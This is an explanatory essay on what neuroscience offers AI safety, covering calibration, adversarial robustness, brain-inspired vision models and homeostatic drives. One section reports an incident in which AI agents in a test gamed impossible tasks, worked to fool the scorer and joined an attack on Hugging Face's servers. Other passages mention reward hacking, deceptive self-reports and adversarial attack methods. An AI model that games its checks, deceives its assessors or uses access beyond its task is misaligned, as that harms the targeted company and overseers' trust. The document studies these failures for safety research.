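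In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues, from DeepMind and Harvard, found this kind of variety in the dopamine neurons of mice. Neurons differed in the size of reward at which their response turned from negative to positive, and in how strongly they responded to good surprises relative to bad ones. These two differences were correlated, as the theory requires, and the researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises these findings and shows that the variety could also come from the way neurons scale their responses to reward, so the learning rule doesn't depend on any one biological mechanism.

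Two papers in Nature have since extended the result. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied the striatum, which receives the dopamine signal. According to AZoLifeSciences' *How the Brain Uses Reinforcement Learning Beyond Just Mean Rewards* (2025), one class of striatal neurons represented the upper part of the range of rewards and another the lower part. Destroying dopamine neurons disrupted the information about variability but not about the average. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) argue that the dopamine neurons also represent when rewards will come.

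*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar evidence from the anterior cingulate cortex, where neurons that were optimistic with one set of pictures tended to be optimistic with another. The correlation was moderate (0.41), but it counts against the idea that the neurons were responding only to features of particular pictures.

In this case, neuroscientists borrowed the idea from AI. DeepMind researchers published distributional reinforcement learning in 2017 because it improved scores on Atari games, and researchers later looked for it in dopamine neurons. Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology describes the 2025 study of the striatum as taking inspiration "in the opposite direction". The discovery is therefore a poor example of neuroscience giving AI a safety mechanism, although it suggests that engineers had found something brains also use.

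It could still matter for safety, because an agent needs the distribution to weigh the worst outcomes, as CVaR does. But like CVaR, it doesn't protect against dangers the agent has never considered.

### Training on noise before data

Engineers measure misplaced confidence by checking a system's calibration. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

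$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

Neural networks are often more confident than their accuracy justifies. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) trace part of this problem to the random connection strengths a network starts with, which make it classify images with high confidence before it has learned anything. In brains, by contrast, the sensory areas produce spontaneous activity before birth, which shapes their connections before the eyes have seen anything.

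Cheon and Paik imitated this by first training networks on images of pure noise with random labels. Since nothing in the noise predicts the label, the best a network can do is assign 10% confidence to each of ten categories. They then trained the networks on between 500 and 32,000 photographs of animals and vehicles.

The noise stage lowered calibration error for every network size and dataset size tested, with the largest reductions in deep networks trained on little data. In the main test, with ten networks in each group, the treated networks' average confidence did not differ significantly from their average accuracy ($p = 0.43$), whereas the ordinary networks were clearly overconfident ($p < 0.001$). The benefit remained in comparisons between networks of equal accuracy. The treated networks were also less confident about photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen in training,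 so low confidence became a better sign of unfamiliar input. KAIST's *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"*, an announcement from the Korean university where the work took place, reports that the study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in April 2026.

This is a real transfer from neuroscience to AI with a measured effect on safety, but the networks had at most six layers. They were also compared with networks that had no treatment for overconfidence, rather than with networks given the best ordinary treatment. The biological parallel is loose, since spontaneous activity in the brain comes in waves and local bursts, and nothing in the womb obviously corresponds to a random label.

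### Calibration in language models

Ordinary engineering offers several other treatments. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that first training an image classifier on a large general dataset cut its calibration error by more than half. Adjusting the "temperature", a constant that divides the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, reduced the remaining error by 14% on one dataset. With scores of 3 and 0 for two possible answers, the network is 95% confident in the first. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 82% without changing the preferred answer. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, add a separate model that estimates the uncertainty of an already trained network. They also use noise, and report better results than the leading alternatives.

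Large language models start with an advantage here because they learn to predict text by assigning probabilities to the next word. Later training can weaken this advantage. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) notes the irony that training on human feedback, which developers use to make models safer, makes their calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives a calibration error of 0.007 on a set of exam questions before this training and 0.074 after it. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures illustrate the effect but are weak evidence of how well calibrated today's leading systems are.

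If the damage comes late in training, a warm-up on noise may be the wrong remedy for language models. Cheon and Paik expect their method to work for any network that outputs probabilities, but they did not test it on a language model. The method helped most when data was scarce, and language models train on enormous amounts of text. A remedy aimed at the later stage seems more promising. For example, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) trained GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers to arithmetic questions, and the model's stated confidence remained fairly well calibrated on new types of question.

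### Acting on doubt

Mineault and colleagues count a system's ability to detect gaps in its own knowledge as part of robustness. Detecting a gap makes the system safer only if it then stops, asks someone or gathers more information.

Calibration matters for this choice. Imagine an AI agent clearing out a company's files. Deleting a useless file is worth 1, deleting a file that somebody needs costs 20, and asking costs 0.1. If $p$ is the probability that the file is useless, the agent should delete it without asking only when

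$$p - 20(1-p) > -0.1$$

which means when $p$ is above about 95%. An agent that is right 90% of the time should ask. If the same agent is overconfident and puts $p$ at 97%, it will delete the file, at an average cost of 1.1.

The agent also needs a reason to abstain when it is unsure. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Training on such a test therefore rewards guessing over abstaining, even in a model that represents its uncertainty perfectly.

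In brains, the signal that registers uncertainty also seems to trigger a response to it. In *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, Dayan and Yu extend the earlier theory to the brief bursts of noradrenaline that follow particular events. They treat these bursts as an interrupt, like the signal that makes a computer drop its current task. Noradrenaline also weakens the influence of expectations on perception and makes connections in the cortex easier to change. An engineer who copied only the detection signal would have to build the response separately.

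*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a proposal for AI modelled on the body's sense of its own internal state, compares gut feelings to methods that make a model decline to answer when its uncertainty passes a threshold. Engineers developed those methods without reference to gut feelings. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that low confidence could trigger more human oversight, and that good calibration could help a system recognise when it needs repair or shutdown. Good calibration would also make better use of the limited time people have to give feedback.

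The right response to uncertainty depends on its source. More information helps if the agent is ignorant, but it can't remove randomness, so an agent facing a fair gamble can only decide whether to take it. An uncertain agent can also stop, which is sensible for software about to delete a file but dangerous for a car in the fast lane. The brain seems to respond to change by learning faster, but this makes a learner easier to mislead. With a gain of 0.8, one misleading observation moves its belief four-fifths of the way to a false value, so an attacker who could trigger faster learning could also change what the system believes.

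All of these responses depend on the system reporting honestly. ARCHES warns that calibrated safety reports may be harder to get from a system that can plan to deceive the people assessing it. Such a system might have an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty and report a different one.

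## Visual cortex and unfamiliar images

Researchers have tried harder to copy the brain directly in vision than in any other area. They have studied the visual cortex for more than 70 years, can show an animal and a network the same image, and can count the images the network gets wrong.

### Adversarial examples and alien errors

The chihuahua that a classifier labelled a microwave is an adversarial example, an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network misread it. To find one, an attacker looks for the most damaging small change:

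$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ \text{loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the network, $\delta$ the change to the image and $\epsilon$ the limit on the size of that change. A common benchmark lets each colour value change by at most 4 out of 255. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates which direction to move each value to increase the network's error, moves it slightly in that direction and repeats.

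These changes do so much damage because their effects add up across many values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the score for "dog" depends on each of them with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. Shifting each value by 4/255 in its harmful direction changes the score by about 24. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.06.

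Mineault and colleagues trace the problem to fragile features, which predict the right label in the training photographs but stop doing so when the image changes slightly. Fragile features far outnumber robust ones, and ordinary training does not discourage a network from using them. Similar attacks work on language models and on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human.

Networks also make strange mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Zador, who wrote the roadmap's section on evolution, uses the term "alien error" for a mistake that no human or animal would make. One classifier labels a cow on sand as a camel because it relies too much on the background. A Tesla drove into a parked private jet after its owner summoned the car. Zador argues that fixing such errors one at a time would never end. He thinks animals avoid them because their vision evolved to pick out predators,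 prey and mates from the background. He proposes training AI on tasks in roughly the order that evolution posed them, starting with skills such as tracking moving objects, but the roadmap does not test this.

Human vision is therefore the model for both problems, although the comparison is partly circular for adversarial examples, because most researchers wouldn't count an altered image as one if the change also affected what people saw.

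### A front end modelled on visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. Classifiers that predicted the neurons' responses better were also more resistant to weak adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three classifiers trained on attacked images.

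They then built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of a classifier with a fixed model of V1. It has three stages:

1. A bank of filters detects edges of many orientations and sizes. The settings come from published measurements of V1 neurons, and training never changes them.
2. Half the units imitate V1's simple cells, which respond to an edge in a particular position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
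3. Each unit's output receives random noise with a variance equal to its activity, because real neurons vary about that much when an animal sees the same image again.

The remaining layers train in the usual way. On a mix of attacks and common distortions such as blur, VOneNets scored about 18 percentage points higher than the ordinary networks, and the main version scored about 3 points higher than the best competing defence. Under the stronger attacks, which reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy almost to chance, the roadmap lists gains of 37 points for one network and 18 for another.

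Even those attacks changed each colour value by at most one step out of 255, a quarter of what the common benchmark allows. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su (2023) found VOneNet's robustness "relatively weak" at standard strengths. Replacing the V1 model with wavelets (standard mathematical filters not tuned to monkey data) and adding simple noise worked much better on small images. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that front ends like VOneNet's do need to match real neurons. Both could be right, since a closer match might improve a V1 model without making it the best available filter.

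NeurIPS (2020) accepted Dapello's paper and published its reviews, which raise another doubt. Several reviewers suspected that most of the protection came from the noise, which can hide a network's weaknesses from an attacker without removing them. One pointed out that dozens of earlier defences had eventually failed. Dapello and colleagues had tried to allow for the noise by averaging ten noisy estimates at each step of the attack. Much of the robustness also remained when they turned the noise off during the attack, which suggests that the later layers had learned something useful from the noise.

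Removing the filters for fine detail makes the network easier to attack but better at recognising blurred images, according to *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024).

Researchers are still building such front ends. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a filter based on electrical connections between retinal cells. With added noise, three versions scored between 69% and 85% under two kinds of attack, compared with a baseline of about 89%. But two of the three did better against projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps, than against a simpler single-step attack. If both attacks had the same size limit, this is a warning sign, because the repeated attack should do at least as much damage.

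### Training on recorded brain activity

Another approach lets the network learn from the neurons directly. It trains on two goals at once:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{class}} + \beta\,L_{\text{match}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{\text{match}}$ penalises internal activity that differs from the recordings, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The roadmap collects the main results, all from before 2025:

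| Recordings | Test | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Small grey images with random noise | 22.5 |
| 188 neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision | Weak attack on images like those in training | 20.9 |
| The same 188 neurons | Weak attack on a different kind of image | 11.1 |
| 458 neurons in macaque V1 | Distorted photographs | 9.0 |

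The gains are large, but each is measured against an ordinary network with no defence. The attack in the second row could change a colour value by at most a quarter of a step, about a sixteenth of the benchmark's limit.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. Mineault and colleagues compared this with matching brain activity in a simulation, where a robust network stood in for the brain and a second network learned from it. On a simple digit-recognition task, the second network scored 45% under attack when it learned only from labels and 62% when it also matched the first network's internal activity. Adversarial training scored 68%, and combining the methods added at most one point. Matching also helped on small photographs, but the benefit shrank and then vanished as the simulated recordings became noisier, which is a serious problem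 for the approach because real recordings are noisy.

A larger study suggests that training on current brain recordings doesn't change networks very much. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, trained an image classifier further on brain data. Its average similarity to brain recordings rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at classifying images fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement in similarity was small but real, since it usually carried over to other sets of recordings.

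### Digital twins of sensory systems

The roadmap's longer-term plan is to build sensory digital twins, networks that predict how an animal's neurons would respond to any image. A twin has a shared core, which processes the image, and a separate readout for each neuron. Researchers could run unlimited experiments on a twin to find out what makes the animal's vision robust. They could also use its predictions in place of noisy recordings when training other networks.

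Mineault and colleagues estimated the data needed from ten earlier studies. The share of a neuron's predictable response that a twin captures follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{share} = \sigma(a \log t + c)$$

Here $t$ is recording time, $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $c$ depend on the brain area. Reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4, a later visual area. A single session with current probes lasts at most three or four hours.

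Pooling data from several animals reduces the recording time needed from each one. In one study, a model with a shared core trained on eight mice needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. But the core improves slowly with more data, and no amount of recording from one neuron can make up for a poor core.

These estimates come from tests on images much like those used in training, so they don't show that a digital twin would be as robust to unfamiliar images as the animal it copies. As of late 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a network on a large scale purely to imitate neurons and then tested it with adversarial attacks.

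### Fooling neurons and people

The case for copying visual neurons assumes that they are hard to fool. Guo, Lee and colleagues tested this in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, 2022). They built a model of 21 recording sites, computed the image changes that should disturb each site most, and showed the altered images to the monkey. They then retrained the model on the responses and repeated the process for six days.

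The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. The gap with adversarially trained units may be larger than measured, because Guo and colleagues could attack the artificial units with full knowledge of the network but had only an approximate model of the brain. With somewhat larger changes, they could make a site respond more strongly to an image it normally ignored than to its favourite kind of image. One site responded this way to an altered picture of a dog that still looked like a dog.

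The experiment measured neurons' firing but did not test what the monkey saw. Perception depends on many neurons together, and an image change designed for one site may have little effect on most of the others. The result is still evidence against the idea that copying individual neurons more closely would work better than adversarial training.

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported that some adversarial images also fooled people who saw them only briefly. More recent experiments have used robust networks to design image changes that shift human judgements.

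### Where robustness stands now

Adversarial training is still the leading defence. It takes a lot of computation and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images, drawbacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as hidden. Researchers have also become better at checking claims of robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the creators of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, retested more than 50 defended models and found that most were over 10 points less robust than claimed.

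Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four strong, adversarially trained classifiers. The classifiers label 71% to 80% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 42% to 62% under AutoAttack. Reznik and colleagues then used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labeling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels.

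Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers had to average 50%, because whenever one in a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed. The experiment did show that none of the four was closer to human judgement than the others. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Classifiers with higher robustness scores did not agree with people more often.

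Adversarial training covers only tiny changes to each training image, but the errors that people wouldn't make mostly occur on images that differ more from the training set. A network can therefore resist tiny changes and still classify images differently from people.

Robust networks resemble brains in some ways. Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses better than any ordinary network. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for small image changes. But these networks became more brain-like through robustness training, without any brain data, so the link between robustness and similarity to brains is weak evidence that copying brains produces robustness.

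### Why Brain-Score stopped rising

Brain-Score is a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to neural recordings. It typically fits a simple mapping from a network's activity to the neurons' responses, then tests how well the mapping predicts responses to new images. If higher scores reliably meant a better copy of the brain, researchers could improve their networks step by step. But Mineault and colleagues found that scores on nine visual datasets had stayed flat for about six years, while AI systems were quickly mastering other benchmarks. The timing is approximate because they used the order of submission in place of dates.

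They suggest three possible reasons. The networks may be too alike, since engineers built most of them for the same goals with similar methods. The scores may also be poor at distinguishing between theories. For example, a language model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the brain responses of English speakers listening to podcasts equally well, although presumably few of the listeners were translating to or from German. Finally, the scores are noisy, and small changes in how researchers calculate them can change the rankings.

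Gokce and colleagues' results fit this account. Across more than 600 networks and eight datasets, similarity to the brain levelled off as networks and their training data grew, and different designs ended up with similar scores. The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the mapping, which raises the score without changing the network. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that similarity keeps rising after performance on standard tasks has levelled off, but with diminishing returns. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares a network's pattern of similarity across brain regions with the pattern between two brains.

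In vision, researchers control the input and know the correct label, yet they still can't tell which training goal the brain uses. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy less accessible parts of the brain or infer its reward functions from recordings. Activity in later areas depends more on the animal's internal state, which researchers can't set as precisely as an image. Moral judgement also has no agreed set of correct answers, so a bad copy would be harder to detect.

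The roadmap mentions one early attempt to train language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions. The training had no detectable benefit, though Mineault and colleagues suggest the researchers may have had too little data.

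## Hunger and other innate drives

Hunger is much simpler to copy from a brain than moral judgement, and Anthony Zador thinks AI safety can learn from it. In an October 2026 essay on hunger for The Transmitter, he argues that in brains a few drives keep lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Large language models have nothing like this. They learn mostly from huge volumes of text, and only a final round of training rewards helpful, harmless behaviour. He calls this last layer a veneer that is easy to strip away.

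### What the agents knew

Zador starts from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

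OpenAI ran a test in which each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of these tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found that they could leave messages for one another. Agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed a scorer would check how they got each answer, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. Some hoped private data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, which led to the attack on the company's servers. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly took part.

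According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information.

This supports Zador's claim that the agents knew. The evidence is more mixed for his claim that they did not care, meaning that this knowledge did not change what they did. In one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part. So a few agents did care in Zador's sense, but most of the others acted as if they cared more about the score and about one another.

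Such words are contentious. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection to how a popular summary of the incident described the agents, as a series of secret civilisations. Zador's definitions mostly avoid this problem because they refer only to what a system represents and how it behaves.

The incident is weaker evidence about the cause. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't show that innate drives would have prevented the behaviour. OpenAI called the main model involved "highly persistent", and training an agent never to give up could produce much the same behaviour.

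### How hunger works

Hunger depends heavily on AgRP neurons, named after agouti-related peptide, one of the chemicals they release. They lie in the arcuate nucleus, a small region at the base of the hypothalamus. A mouse has on the order of 10,000 of them in a brain of about 70 million neurons.

Byrnes describes the neurons' main inputs and outputs in a reply to SlimeMoldTimeMold, a pair of bloggers who see feedback control as the key to psychology. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which excites the neurons. A full gut releases peptide YY and fat cells release leptin, both of which inhibit them. The neurons therefore combine information about the last meal and long-term reserves.

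Some outputs of these neurons reach brainstem areas that control pain tolerance, since a starving animal does better to look for food than to nurse an injury. Others reduce the heat the body produces, which saves energy but risks mild hypothermia. The neurons also influence the conscious feeling of hunger and the motivation systems that make eating attractive.

Experiments show that these neurons cause eating. In 2011 researchers gave mice an artificial receptor that let a drug switch the neurons on or off. Switching them on made the mice eat much more, burn less energy and put on fat, according to Affinage (2026), a digest of findings about individual genes. Switching them off in hungry mice reduced how much they ate.

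Hunger neurons contain no information about refrigerators or restaurants, but hunger can still influence elaborate plans that involve them. In Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus and brainstem signal good and bad outcomes, and the learning subsystem learns to predict these signals. A plan becomes attractive when its predicted consequences are good. Byrnes gives the example of someone who skips a drink now to avoid needing the toilet later. The bladder isn't full yet, so the person is acting on discomfort they foresee.

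Cues that predict food quickly quieten AgRP neurons, before the food can replenish the body's energy. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (2026) reports that anticipating a fast quickly activates them, through a signal from the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus. So hunger reflects expected shortages as well as present ones.

Hunger also changes how an animal weighs danger. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* traces an indirect route from AgRP neurons through the lateral hypothalamus to the tail of the striatum, where hunger weakens the dopamine signal that reinforces avoidance. Hungry mice therefore explore more and take more risks. This is a good example of the control Zador has in mind, because a small group of cells adjusts a learning signal elsewhere in the brain. It is less reassuring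 as a model for safe AI because it makes the animal less careful.

### Is there a separate steering subsystem?

Beyond the specific case of hunger, Byrnes claims that the hypothalamus and brainstem form a distinct steering subsystem that sets the goals for everything the rest of the brain learns. The best recent support for this comes from counting cell types.

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) review new atlases of the mouse brain, which sort millions of cells by the genes they use. The greatest variety of cell types is deep in the brain, in the brainstem (which includes the midbrain), hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, rather than in the cortex, where many neuroscientists had expected it. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have far more neurons but mostly repeat the same few types.

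Chen and Macosko express the difference as a power law:

$$T \propto N^{b}$$

$T$ is the number of cell types in a region, $N$ is the number of neurons and $b$ is the exponent. They put $b$ below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. If the exponents were 0.3 and 1.2, for example, ten times as many neurons would mean about twice as many cell types in a learning region and about 16 times as many in a steering region.

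They explain the pattern by what each subsystem has to do. A general learning algorithm can run on many copies of one circuit, much as engineers can enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly compares the cortex to an untrained network. Innate behaviour needs special-purpose machinery. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in a precise order so that food does not enter the airway, and an animal that had to learn this by trial and error could choke.

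Stimulation experiments link individual drives to specific groups of cells deep in the brain. Chen and Macosko report that activating different groups in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea, the need for air or the experience of isolation. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and, in one case, extreme generosity.

These findings fit the hypothesis but don't independently confirm it. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing. Their interpretation depends on Byrnes, but the cell counts don't, because they come from published atlases, including one that Chen and Macosko led.

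A region could also need many cell types for reflexes such as breathing and swallowing without supplying rewards, so we can't tell from the number of cell types alone how much of the brainstem works as a reward function. The thalamus also complicates the interpretation, because it belongs to the group with the most varied cells but Chen and Macosko leave it out of their list of steering regions.

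Other evidence blurs the line between the learning and steering subsystems. Byrnes places the amygdala in the learning subsystem, although researchers have traced individual differences in innate fear to separate routes into it. Drives, which belong to the steering subsystem, change within a lifetime. Chen and Macosko mention changes at puberty, with body fat and with social rank, and compare them to updating a variable in a program, as opposed to the gradual learning of the cortex. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any change in a steering region could count as an updated variable.

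Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning is the right description of brains. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes recounts an argument with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, who dislikes the term because it suggests that reward comes from the environment and that brains maximise a sum of future rewards, with later rewards given steadily less weight. Byrnes replies that if the brain's algorithms appeared on a code-sharing site, everyone in AI would call them reinforcement learning.

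Zador's argument requires only that a few drives, such as hunger, be hard for the rest of the brain to overrule. It doesn't require a clean anatomical division. A dieter may know that another meal is unnecessary and still think about food all afternoon. Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 often curb hunger when this knowledge doesn't. Hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the receptor for that hormone, though parts of the learning subsystem carry it too.

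Innate drives with lasting control over behavior can still lead to bad results when the world changes. Caribou time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat respond to temperature, so in a warming climate the herds arrive at the wrong time. People's appetite for calories was useful when food was scarce but now contributes to obesity. Chen and Macosko compare this with reward hacking in AI, citing a program that played a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. An AI with a fixed drive would likewise be unable to correct any mistake in that drive.

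Chen and Macosko nevertheless see a gap in today's models like the one Zador describes. Developers train a powerful learner and then adjust its behaviour using human judgements, whereas evolution gave animals many opposing drives that check one another. They suggest that part of the alignment problem comes from leaving out this structure, but they do not propose or test a design.

### Reward for getting closer to a target

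Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked out the mathematics of such drives in the early 2010s. In their theory, an animal has a target for each internal quantity, such as blood sugar or body temperature. Its drive $D$ measures how far it is from those targets, and its reward is the fall in the drive. With squared distances, a simple version is

$$D(h) = \sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

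where $h_i$ is the level of quantity $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its target. Suppose an animal's food reserves stand at 4, the target is 10 and each meal adds 2:

| Meal | Level afterwards | Squared distance from target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 36 | |
| First | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 12 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal becomes less rewarding each time and eventually becomes unpleasant. Byrnes makes the same point about doughnuts, which taste good after a long day but stop being rewarding by the tenth. Reward in this sense is a signal in the brain, not a property of the doughnut.

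An animal with several needs will also tend to keep them in balance. If its food is at 4 and its water at 8, with a target of 10 for each, a unit of 2 is worth 20 as food and only 4 as water, so it should eat first. After two meals, its food is also at 8, and another meal is worth the same as a drink. If every unit of food or water earned one point, the animal would have no reason to prefer either and could die of thirst while it had plenty of food.

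Under this definition, such an animal cannot gain by starving itself to enjoy the recovery, because the fall subtracts as much reward as the recovery adds. Falling from 10 to 4 brings a reward of −36, and climbing back to 10 brings +36. If later rewards count for less, the result is a net loss. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, a fall in one step and a recovery in the next are together worth $-36 + 0.9 \times 36 = -3.6$.

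This holds in general. Adding up the discounted rewards and collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(h_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} D(h_t)$$

The animal's starting state fixes the first term, so the animal can increase the total only by making the second term smaller, which means staying close to the targets from then on. Keramati and Gutkin used this result to argue that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same problem. However, the result assumes a steadily discounted sum of rewards, and Sennesh doubts that brains maximise such a sum.

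Real hunger is also more complicated than the formula, which subtracts the current level from a set target. Byrnes points out that AgRP neurons have no obvious stored target and no component that does this subtraction. They respond to a mixture of hormones and affect several systems at once, and the animal's weight settles where these influences balance.

### Would it stop making paperclips?

The NeuroAI roadmap suggests that an agent with homeostatic rewards would not turn the world into paperclips. This is right in the simplest case. If we replace the food in the table with paperclips, an agent with a target of 10 makes three batches of two and stops, because it would lose 4 points by making a fourth. An agent that earns a point per paperclip gets 2 points for every batch, no matter how many it has already made.

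But this works only if the target applies to paperclips. Suppose instead that the AI has a homeostatic drive to keep its battery charged and an ordinary reward of one point per paperclip. When the battery is full, the drive contributes nothing, but the next paperclip is still worth a point. The AI will recharge and then go back to making paperclips. A single unlimited reward brings the problem back even if the others are limited, so a designer would have to limit every reward.

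The size of the target also matters, since a factory with a target in the trillions for next week's output would be little safer than one with no target. For broader tasks, such as curing a disease or running a company, it is hard to say which quantity should have a target.

### Keeping several quantities in balance

Today's language models usually receive goals in words. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether such models can pursue a limited goal described this way. In simple text-based simulations, a model chose its actions over many steps and saw the results. In some simulations, it had to keep one or more quantities near a target, where too much was as bad as too little. In others, it had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it, or divide its effort between goals with diminishing returns.

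The models often began well, which suggests that they had understood the task. Later in some runs, the model would ignore the target and push a quantity ever higher, or concentrate on one goal and neglect the others. It usually did not recover. Pihlakas and colleagues concluded that the models looked balanced but were still inclined to maximise one thing without limit.

The failures are striking because a program of a few lines could do these tasks by comparing the level with the target and taking the difference. Confusion over a long text could be the cause, but it would more naturally produce random errors than a steady upward drift. Alternatively, the model may copy its own earlier moves, so that a short run of increases leads to more increases.

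These experiments began with models that are now well behind the best, and today's agents work reliably for much longer, so the specific failures may no longer occur. The results are also only indirect evidence about homeostatic reward, because the targets were in the instructions and played no part in training. A fairer test of Zador's idea would train two agents on the same task, one with a homeostatic reward and one without, and compare how they behave when they have enough.

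### Making sure of a limited target

An agent with a modest target may still go to extremes to make sure it has reached it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that wants a fixed number of paperclips can never be certain it has them, so it may keep counting them and building better counting instruments.

If the agent that has made its 10 paperclips sees a 1% chance that it miscounted and has only 9, the expected squared distance is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$, so a recount that removed the doubt would be worth 0.01. That reward is tiny, but it is more than the agent can get from doing nothing. If there is also a 1% chance that thieves will take all 10, the expected squared distance from theft is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, so the agent has a hundred times as much reason to prevent it. It might hire guards, build a spare factory or lock up anyone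 who looks suspicious.

Penalizing the agent for effort helps with the first case. If every action carries a penalty of 0.05, the recount is no longer worthwhile, but protection against theft still is, unless the penalty is so high that the agent does very little. The designer also has to make sure the penalty reflects harm to other people and not just the agent's own time.

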